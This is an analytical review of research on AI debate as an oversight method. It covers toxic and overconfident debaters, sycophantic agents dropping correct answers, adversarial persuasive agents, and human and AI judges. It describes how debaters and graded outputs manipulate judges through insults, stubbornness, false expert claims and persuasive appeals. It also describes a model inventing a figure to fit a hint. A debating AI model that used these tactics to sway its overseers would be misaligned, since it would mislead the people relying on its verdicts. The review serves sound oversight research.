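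Both agents were constructive in the control debates. For the other debates, Mangold picked one agent at random and instructed it to be toxic at a set level. Mild toxicity meant sarcasm and smugness, moderate meant belittling the opponent and dismissing its arguments as idiotic, and heavy meant open insults and contempt. Mangold dropped the heavy level because Llama refused to write so many of the insults. Moderately toxic debates lasted 11.75 turns on average, 25% longer than the control debates, which averaged 9.4. It seemed to Mangold that the civil agents used the extra turns to repeat their arguments, calm things down and clear up misunderstandings.

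Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold repeated the experiment with two smaller models, running about 1,000 debates at each level, and also recorded who won.

| | Llama 3.1 (405B) | GPT-OSS (120B) | Mistral Small (24B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns, both agents civil | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Mild toxicity | 11.5 (+22%) | 10.9 (+42%) | 15.1 (+83%) |
| Moderate toxicity | 11.8 (+25%) | 12.5 (+63%) | 13.1 (+58%) |
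| Heavy toxicity | Too many refusals | 13.4 (+74%) | 20.1 (+143%) |
| Toxic agent's win rate | 60–61% | 61–64% | 74–75% |
| First speaker's win rate | 68–69% | 66% | 58–62% |

Larger models may withstand toxicity better, as they suggest, but the three models come from three different companies and differ in much more than size.

With Llama and GPT-OSS, speaking first helped an agent more than being toxic did. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold think the first argument may act as an anchor for the agent that replies. The effect seems to depend on the task. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), speaking order mattered more than the other two settings tested, but it made little difference on five of the datasets. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem between debaters by having both write their opening arguments at the same time. (Whether order sways a judge is a separate matter.)

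### Did the insults persuade anyone?

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold conclude that toxicity makes an agent more persuasive. A simpler explanation is that an agent playing a contemptuous character may rarely say "convinced", which would help it win if debates last until one side gives in.

The lengths of the debates allow a rough test. Suppose each civil agent has a 10% chance of conceding on each of its turns. A debate between two civil agents then lasts about 10 turns, and each side wins half the time. If a toxic agent has a 5% chance of conceding and its civil opponent still has a 10% chance, the average chance per turn falls to 7.5%. The debate then lasts about 13 turns, and the toxic agent wins two thirds of the time. It wins more often because it concedes less often, even though its insults have no effect on its opponent.

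In this simple model, if toxicity only makes the toxic agent more stubborn, it multiplies the length of the debate by twice that agent's win rate (here, 2 × ⅔ ≈ 1.33). The table compares that prediction with the results, averaged over toxicity levels.

| Model | Predicted rise in length | Actual rise | Implied change in the civil agent's chance of conceding per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21% | 23% | −2% |
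| GPT-OSS | 25% | 60% | −22% |
| Mistral | 50% | 95% | −23% |

The Llama results are about what one would expect if the only change were that the toxic agent conceded less. With the other two models, the civil agent seems to have conceded less too. None of these results suggest that insults made the opponent more likely to concede. The calculation is crude because a real agent's chance of conceding probably rises as the debate goes on, but accounting for that would make the civil agents look even less willing to concede. A better test would add a polite agent that is as unwilling to concede as the toxic one, which neither study did.

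Two of the paper's other claims don't match its figures. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold write in their introduction that toxic agents need "significantly fewer rounds" to convince an opponent, but toxic debates were longer at every toxicity level and with every model. They also report that GPT-OSS won less often when it was more toxic, perhaps because extreme rudeness provokes resistance. They base this on win rates of 57% for the side in favour and 43% for the side against at mild toxicity, and 44% and 56% at heavy toxicity. These rates add up to 100% at every level, including the one with no toxic agent, so they appear to show which side of the question won, not whether the toxic agent did. The study therefore doesn't show whether worse insults help or hurt an agent's chances of winning.

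The topics also have no correct answers, so we can't tell whether the agents that gave in were right to do so. A stubborn agent can influence others without being more accurate. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* found this with three models identifying plant diseases from images. Grok 4.20 revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, but another model, Qwen-VL, cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as grounds for changing a verdict.

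### Debaters that become surer of winning

Debaters can also escalate by becoming more certain. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model was assigned a side, gave three speeches and could not concede, a format close to that of an oversight debate. After each speech, the model privately stated its chance of winning.

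The debaters' average confidence that they would win rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the final speech. Since each debate has only one winner, the average should have been 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%.

New evidence can't justify both debaters becoming more confident, because a point that improves one side's chances of winning reduces the other's. Each model stated its chances before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. That might justify some optimism at the start, when the model had read only its own speech. By the end, it had read three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's, so the one unseen speech justified less optimism.

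Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves and tried changing the instructions.

| Condition | After first speech | After last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies that see each other's estimates | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| Copies informed that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Instruction to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |

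Showing each model its opponent's estimate made almost no difference, so there is no sign that a confident opponent made a model less confident. Asking models to consider how they might lose removed most of the rise in their confidence. Human debaters can be overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average.

These figures measure confidence in winning, not in being right. They also come from estimates given outside the speeches, so they don't show whether the speeches sounded more certain. Prasad and Nguyen also couldn't establish who had won, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

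Multi-agent discussions of questions with known answers show a similar rise in confidence. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. This may be partly because confidence had less room to rise in the second group, but even the first group ended with confidence near 90%. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the model Ministral gave an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 on hard maths problems but was right 14.4% of the time.

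Confidence may still influence an opponent. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to be persuaded by a more confident argument. It is unclear whether they responded to the stated confidence or the confident arguments were better. Confidence did not always prevail, since discussion corrected the first speaker in 577 cases where it had been over 90% sure of a wrong answer.

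### Agents that abandon correct answers

An oversight debate is unlikely to work if the debater with the right answer gives it up. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had three agents each answer a question, then gave them two rounds to revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning. They tested ten combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

On common-sense questions, the majority answer became less accurate after discussion in all ten groups. On a test of general knowledge, a group of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. On grade-school maths, six of the ten groups improved. Overall, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to do so when no other agent in the group agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues then told the agents that they would earn a point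 for each correct answer. This didn't reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases increased them.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, blame *sycophancy*, which they use to mean agreeing with another agent for the sake of harmony. They looked at discussions that began in disagreement, with at least one agent holding the right answer. When two copies of Llama 3.3 70B discussed common-sense questions, 86% of these discussions ended without both agents giving the right answer. This figure includes discussions in which one agent kept the right answer and the other never accepted it. Overall accuracy was only slightly lower than a single agent's, at 83.7% compared with 85.0%.

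Adding a judge to choose between the two answers cut the failure rate to 41%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a judge can't leave a disagreement unresolved. Picking at random between a right answer and a wrong one would fail half the time, so the judge did only slightly better than chance in these cases.

Yao and colleagues instructed agents to behave at different points on a scale from "peacemaker" to "troublemaker". Groups of peacemakers generally did worst. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two types, though when Qwen and Llama discussed common-sense questions, accuracy was highest with two troublemakers. Accuracy on those questions ranged only from 79.0% to 82.1%. A troublemaker in this study was independent and willing to disagree, but not abusive, so these results favour dissent but don't show that insults help.

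Pressure can make models abandon correct answers even when it comes without an argument. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models by telling each that several others unanimously preferred a different answer. On average, models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers to multiple-choice questions and 71.0% when they had to recall a fact without options. A debater could apply the same pressure with an appeal to authority such as "every other model rejects this answer".

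An agent that never changes its mind can't be corrected. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o gave up 85% of its wrong answers after three turns of persuasion towards the right one, but it also gave up 51% of its correct answers after three turns of misleading persuasion.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that some agents changed their answers when asked to reconsider them without seeing anyone else's. Accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2% after agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% after they read their peers' reasoning. A study that counts every change as capitulation will therefore overstate how easily agents give in to pressure and miss the benefits of discussion.

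A concession may also hide what a model has worked out. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had given up a correct answer to join a majority, and found that they still represented the intermediate fact that had led to that answer. Strengthening this representation restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in a Gemma model. A judge should therefore be careful about treating a concession made under pressure as proof that the debater was wrong.

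### The tone of a critique

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) comes closest to testing how a critic's tone affects the agent it criticises. GPT-4o critiqued another model's reasoning in either a polite or an authoritative tone, without access to the right answer. The other model could then revise its answer.

An authoritative tone worked better than a polite one on 500 maths problems, each with a wrong hint from a confident user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 95.4% of the time before the critique, 94.4% after a polite critique and 98.0% after an authoritative one. The results were very different on questions about cause and effect. The table shows how the rates changed, in percentage points, when the critique was authoritative instead of polite.

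| Model | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +14.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +12.5 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +14.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +8.2 | +9.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.8 | −1.0 |

GPT-3.5 abandoned more correct answers without correcting more of its mistakes. Llama and Claude changed both right and wrong answers more often, which suggests the firmer tone made them more compliant without making them much better at telling good criticism from bad. In the earlier counting example, a stern demand to recount might get the proposer to correct a wrong answer of 53, but it might also get the proposer to give up the right answer, 47.

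The critiques also differed in content, not just tone. In one of Chang and Geng's polite examples, the reviewer repeated the user's wrong hint and suggested that Claude had missed a fee. Claude then invented a fee to reach the hinted total. In an authoritative example, the reviewer pointed out that Llama had calculated 45 but answered 50. That information is useful in any tone, and it may explain much of the improvement on maths. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and an authoritative critique is quite different from a hostile one.

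### A single persuasive dissenter

Misleading agents can do a lot of damage without being rude. In *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues placed one adversarial agent in a group of AI agents, where it argued coherently and confidently for wrong answers. The group's accuracy fell by 10–40%, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%.

Adding agents or rounds didn't reliably help, and neither did simple warnings in the prompt. Two techniques that normally improve a model's output could make the attack stronger: generating several arguments and picking the best, and looking up supporting documents. Both can make a flawed argument seem more credible, even when the documents are poor.

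### What carries over to oversight debate

Most of these agents were free to change their answers, and some of the prompts encouraged it. Wynn and colleagues, for example, asked each agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. By contrast, Khan and colleagues assigned each debater a side, and Kenton and colleagues gave critics no reward for conceding. If the opponent never gives in and the number of rounds is fixed, a toxic debater can't win by outlasting it.

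Penalties for conceding could still work even though Wynn and colleagues' points scheme failed, because they only mentioned a reward in the prompt, whereas training changes the model itself. Debaters also have good reason to treat their opponents as outsiders, and in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), agents conformed less to wrong answers from an outside group than to those from their own.

A drawback of assigning sides is that one debater may have to argue for something it doesn't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs. This helps the honest side when the model's belief is correct, but helps the wrong side when it isn't.

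Critics are probably more likely to capitulate in formats that let them agree with the proposer, such as the one Elasky and colleagues used, because a proposer with a wrong answer could try to pressure them into agreeing. Developers who use such a format should check how often critics withdraw a correct objection after the proposer becomes more forceful.

Growing overconfidence is more likely to carry over, because Prasad and Nguyen's debaters already had assigned sides and couldn't concede. A debater that is sure it is winning may see no need to answer a damaging objection. Asking it to consider how it could lose is a cheap precaution, though training might undo the benefit if the judge rewards certainty. (Whether training also teaches debaters to be hostile is a question for experiments that train them.)

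Even if the honest debater never concedes, it may waste words replying to insults. Mangold's civil agents seem to have lost time this way, but nobody has measured how much evidence such replies displace in an oversight debate.

An experiment could measure this using questions with known answers. The honest debater would face the same false argument in calm, politely insistent and insulting versions, and researchers would count how often its next turn contained the correct refutation. The politely insistent version would separate the effect of insults from that of stubbornness, which the toxicity simulations couldn't do. If the refutation appeared equally often in all three conditions, any remaining harm would have to come from the judge's response to the insults.

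## Experiments with human judges

Even if the honest debater ignores the insults and gives the refutation, the judge still has to act on it. Since 2022, researchers have asked people to judge debates on questions with known answers, and most of the later results favour debate. But none of these experiments made a debater hostile, so they mainly show how well people judge when the rhetoric is restrained.

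### From no gain to a gain

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long passage write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. The judges, who hadn't read the whole passage, didn't pick the right answer more often when they saw the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

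In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues had people, most of them from New York University's debate team, argue about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. After each round, the judge could ask questions and decide whether to continue. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which one person argued unopposed. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges did no better with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 debated poorly and often repeated quotations. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, and judges were right 87% of the time in those cases.

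Khan and colleagues used the same kind of story with stronger AI debaters and did find a gain. Their human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. Judges who were at least 75% sure after reading a debate were right more often, 94% of the time.

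### What a verified quotation can check

In both successful experiments, the debaters could prove that a passage was in the story. Khan and colleagues' program labelled a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and unverified otherwise. Michael and colleagues highlighted certified quotations in yellow and let debaters use them for up to 250 of the 750 characters in a turn.

Without such a tool, a debater could invent a version of the story that supported its answer, and the judge would have no way to tell. A claim like "The story makes it clear that the captain was afraid" appeals to the story's authority but rests entirely on the debater's word. A verified quotation lets the judge read what the source actually asserted, which is one of Walton's critical questions about experts. His questions about expertise and bias don't arise, because a story is the final authority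 on its own events.

A judge can know that a quote is genuine without knowing what it means in context. For example, suppose the debaters disagree about whether a captain turned back because of a storm, and the story contains these two sentences: "'I turned back because of the storm,' the captain told the crew. It was a good lie, and they believed it."

| What the dishonest debater quotes | Program's label | What the judge can't tell from the label |
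|---|---|---|
| "I turned back because of the storm" | Verified | The next sentence calls this a lie |
| "they believed it", as proof that the storm was the reason | Verified | The crew's belief doesn't support the conclusion |
| "The captain was terrified of the storm" | Unverified | Whether the story makes the same point in other words |

The honest debater can deal with the first two by quoting "It was a good lie". A consultant has no opponent to do this, and the results of Michael and colleagues suggest that having such an opponent matters more than the amount of quotation. Consultants gave the judge more new certified text per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters against 362), yet judges were less accurate after consultancies. In about half of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

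The program also checks only the quoted words, so a debater can put an insult or a claim of certainty next to a genuine quotation. The quotation may then make the rest of the turn look better supported than it is.

### Choosing the most persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues studied what happens when debaters get better at winning. To make debaters more persuasive without retraining any models, they had a debater write up to 16 versions of each argument and another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They then ran a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

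Debaters won more easily when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their persuasiveness, so the judge became more accurate as debaters improved. Among consultants, selecting for persuasiveness helped those arguing for the wrong answer more. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had made them good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for false ones. The rise in accuracy with persuasiveness was measured with AI judges, while the human judges' 88% accuracy was measured with the most persuasive debaters.

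This is encouraging, but picking the best of 16 drafts is a weak test of what debaters might do to win. If one draft in 1,000 contained an insult, only 1.6% of 16-draft sets would include one, so the selecting model could rarely choose it. Training, by contrast, makes whatever wins more common in the next set of drafts.

The most common reason human judges erred after a debate was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

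### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong opinions. Its 68 judges, selected from 650 candidates, were split evenly between people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and people with skeptical views. They rated specific claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judges gave their ratings before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and each format had 448 sessions.

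| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. It beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges, but by only 4.7 points among skeptical ones, a lead that could be due to chance.

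Debate was especially good at helping judges keep a right answer they already had. Mainstream judges who began with the right answer abandoned it 13% of the time after a debate and 36% after a consultancy. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges who had started with the right one about half the time.

Rahman and colleagues also compared the judges' confidence with their results using the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the two. A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

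The debaters' prompt restrained their rhetoric somewhat. It called for persuasive rhetoric as well as logic, but also for a "scholarly yet assertive tone", with deductions for unsupported claims. The consultants' prompt had no such instruction about tone, and its judging criteria included "emotional resonance where appropriate". Some of debate's advantage could therefore come from the instructions rather than the presence of an opponent. That part is probably small, because two AI models that classified the arguments rarely found emotional strategies, such as building rapport or telling stories, in either format. Presenting conflicting evidence was the most common strategy in both.

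The evidence was also harder to check than in the story experiments. Debaters marked their own evidence and added the address of a source, so a marker didn't necessarily mean that a program had matched the words. Walton's other questions also apply here, because a scientific paper can be biased or contradict other papers in a way that a story can't.

### Scientific claims without quotations

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects, including supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion. For each subject they wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one session and wasn't allowed to look anything up.

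In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, the honest debater defended the true statement that a ban on supersonic passenger flights had constrained an existing market, and pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent had to defend the false claim that the government had funded exploratory research and then given up because such flights weren't viable. It wrote that you "cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". This line is forceful but unsupported, and the judge had no verified quotations to check either side against.

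Accuracy still rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while it fell slightly in consultancies. The percentages correspond to the following numbers of judges:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 |
| Right at the start | 41 | 38 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 18 (44% of those who were right) | 4 (11%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 16 (41% of those who were wrong) | 19 (35%) |
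| Right at the end | 39 (48.8%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57% → 73% | 58% → 68% |

The judges in the debate group started below 50% accuracy, so some of their improvement could be regression to the mean. But that wouldn't explain why, after a debate, judges who were wrong changed their minds about three times as often as judges who were right. After a consultancy, both groups changed their minds about equally often. Their confidence rose more than it did after a debate, but their accuracy didn't improve.

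The final accuracy, 57.6%, is much less impressive than the improvement. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the judges could have ended up no better than chance. Judges who began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist, improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, which means most of them were still wrong. People did better in the story experiments, where the debaters could show them evidence.

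### Panels of human judges

Combining several judges' verdicts could reduce the effect of one person's weakness for rhetoric. Carro and colleagues tested this by forming 72 groups of three from people who had separately judged the same debate. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by each judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

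Weighting by confidence therefore got just two more groups right than a majority vote. It could also backfire if debaters escalate. Suppose two judges pick the right answer with 40% confidence each, and a third falls for a debater's bluster and picks the wrong one with 90% confidence. A majority vote gives the right verdict, but adding up the judges' confidence gives the wrong one by 90 to 80. The consultancies show that a persuasive speaker can raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. An overseer would need to check that the more confident judges are still more accurate when debaters are trying to raise their confidence.

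Discussion among the judges didn't improve their accuracy. In another condition, two to four judges discussed the debate in a chat room. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, though their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

### AI judges in the same debates

The results were mixed when AI models judged these debates. The table shows models without any special instructions about what to believe.

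| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so a debate could add little. Gemma, a very small model, started out fairly accurate and ended up no better than chance.

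To make the AI judges more like people with opinions, Carro and colleagues instructed some to hold a true general belief about the subject and others a false one. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, whereas people with false beliefs became more accurate. However, the prompt asked the judge both to stay in character and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, so Claude may have kept to its belief partly because it was told to stay in character. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar instructions, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

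Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone correct judge switched to the majority's wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone incorrect judge switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. The judges who were right had been slightly more confident before the discussion. The pattern was the same in panels of seven copies (16.5% against 8.6%), but it reversed in panels of different models with different personas, where judges in the minority were more likely to switch when they were wrong than when they were right.

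Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when the judges are all alike, but they acknowledge that the judges with false beliefs may just have followed their instructions more firmly. Their result also isn't evidence about human panels, where discussion changed few verdicts in either direction.

Rahman and colleagues got a better result from AI judges by giving GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. These judges were right 77.3% of the time after debates. When the debaters also saw the judge's profile and were told to use it to their advantage, accuracy was 78.5%. So tailoring arguments to the judge did no visible harm when both sides could do it, but this doesn't show what would happen if only the dishonest side could.

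### Trusting the AI because it is usually right

Judges can defer to an AI even when it uses no rhetoric. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) began by reanalysing an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. They seemed to have learned to question the model and catch its mistakes.

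Less encouragingly, Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that people who answered general-knowledge questions correctly had written fewer messages to the model (4.5 on average) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people wrote no messages. This suggests that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

That strategy can be more accurate than either partner alone without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 75% of the rest. Together they score 40% + 0.75 × 60% = 85%, even though the person hasn't caught any of the model's errors on the questions where they needed help. The person's contribution disappears once the model knows everything they know.

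Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered hard questions with help from GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. A group that also read a short AI-written argument for each answer reached 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone. The arguments didn't respond to each other, so the setup resembled the single-turn debates that Parrish and colleagues had tested.

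The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of AI-written research questions. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting all of them would have done as well.

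On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Several said this was because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing is weak evidence when the searcher doesn't know the subject. Suppose GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and a layperson's search would expose one in ten of its wrong answers. A search that turns up nothing should then raise confidence only from 75% to 77%.

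These participants weren't judging a multi-turn debate, and a good critic could have pointed them to the contradiction they missed. The finding still matters for debates between a proposer and a critic, because a judge who knows that the proposer is usually right has a reason to side with it before reading the critique. The proposer could exploit this by citing its own record, an appeal to authority that may well be true. The judge could fairly give that record some weight, but it doesn't answer a specific objection.

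### What kept the debaters civil

None of these experiments compared calm debaters with hostile ones. Several features of their designs also made escalation unlikely.

| Experiment | Who wrote the arguments | Limit on length | Other influences on the rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | People | One argument per side | No chance to answer an opponent |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters; GPT-4 | 750 characters a turn | Certified quotations; judges tended to punish obvious lies |
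| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 150 words a turn | Instruction to trust only verified quotations |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | A word limit per argument | Request for "persuasive rhetoric", but also for a scholarly tone and cited evidence |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 words a turn | Request for both logic and "persuasive rhetoric", with nothing about tone |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-3.5 | One argument per side | No chance to answer an opponent |

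Carro and colleagues set looser rules than Rahman and colleagues. Both asked for persuasive rhetoric, but only Rahman and colleagues asked for a scholarly tone and cited sources. Still, asking a model to be persuasive doesn't mean asking for abuse, and developers train chat models to avoid abuse. In Mangold's simulations, Llama refused to write many of the worst insults even when instructed to. A model trained to win debates may be less restrained.

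Michael and colleagues worked out what had gone wrong in each mistaken verdict, which provides some evidence on how often style misleads people. Judging by their percentages, there were 24 mistakes in the debates between people. Rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge in two of them, and the judge had relied on superficial behaviour in three. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 11, and the judge had overlooked a clear argument in nine. A mistake could have more than one cause. Style was thus a minor problem among skilled debaters with no particular reason to be hostile. But the count leaves out verdicts that were right for the wrong reasons, so it probably understates how often style influenced the judge.

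Nobody told the judges in these experiments to punish lying, but they usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. In at least one debate, the dishonest debater exploited this by convincing the judge that the honest one had lied. Punishing lies makes false accusations of lying more useful, so an overseer who wants judges to punish lies should also have them ask the accuser for the quotation that proves the charge.

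These studies leave it unclear whether an insult would help or hurt a debater with a human judge. Some judges might take the target's irritation as a sign of a weak case, as Schopenhauer's advice suggests, while others might hold the insult against the debater who wrote it. The closest evidence is the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which human judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with a manipulative style. Reliably detecting a shift of that size takes roughly 530 judgments with the style and another 530 without it. Carro and colleagues had 92 judges in their main debate condition, and Michael and colleagues had 154 debates between people, so both teams could easily have missed such a shift even if some of their debaters had used a manipulative style.

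## Experiments on whether AI judges are swayed by authority and persuasive wording

Training by debate requires far more verdicts than people could give, so the judge is usually another AI model. That model learned from human writing, where claims that are stated confidently or endorsed by an expert are often right. To test whether these signals mislead AI judges, researchers change the wording around an answer without changing the answer.

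### Persuasive wording around wrong solutions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. AI judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasion. The researchers tried seven kinds of persuasion, with five versions of each.

They tested 14 judges. The table covers the four with the fullest reported results, giving 24 cases for each kind of persuasion (four judges on six benchmarks). The averages include the cases where persuasion backfired.

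| Kind of persuasion | What it appeals to | Cases in which the score rose | Average change, four judges | Average change, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge's own past verdicts | 22 of 24 | +3.2% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | The effort behind the solution | 23 | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Identity | The judge's role as a logical evaluator | 20 | +1.8% | About 0 |
| Authority | An expert's approval | 18 | +1.5% | −1.0% |
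| Flattery | The judge's expertise | 16 | +0.4% | −1.1% |
| Majority | Widespread agreement | 11 | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity | The author's difficulties | 7 | −1.0% | −1.8% |

Hwang and colleagues report higher averages, such as 2.5% for authority, because they count only the cases in which the score rose. By that measure, even appealing to pity seems to help, although it lowered the score in 17 of 24 cases. They conclude that every judge was vulnerable, and each was swayed by at least one kind of persuasion. But most of the effect of citing an expert came from GPT-3.5, which raised its scores by 4.6%. GPT-4o lowered its scores slightly for solutions that cited an expert, and more for those that claimed most people agreed.

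These shifts are small, since a 3% rise on a score of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point. The judges' ordinary leniency was a bigger problem. Qwen 2.5 14B gave the faulty solutions an average of 3.5 out of 5 even without persuasion. Larger models weren't reliably harder to sway, and Llama 3.1 70B was swayed more often than the 8B version.

Combining appeals worked better than using one alone. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, appealing to its past verdicts raised scores by about 2.4%, and citing an expert raised them by about 1.4%. Doing both raised them by 7.1%, nearly twice the sum of the separate effects. The paper lists only the ten most effective of the 21 possible pairs, so the other pairs had smaller effects. A debater with several turns could add a new appeal in each one.

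The effect persisted when the judge compared two solutions side by side, which is closer to a debate. Qwen compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions, and the researchers added persuasion to only one solution in each pair. That solution won 36% of comparisons before the persuasion was added, 42% with an appeal to the judge's past verdicts and 41% with an expert's approval. Nearly all of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties. With only 100 questions, a rise of five or six points could be partly luck.

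### False expert opinions and newer judges

The newest judge in that experiment was GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. The closest newer test is in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), where four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, assessed whether AI agents had completed tasks. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files, so they could check the results themselves.

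Each judge assessed the agent's work twice, first without a hint and then with one in its instructions that presented the opposite of its first verdict as an expert's confident finding. If the first verdict was correct, the hint was false. These false hints overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one example, a judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still failed the agent.

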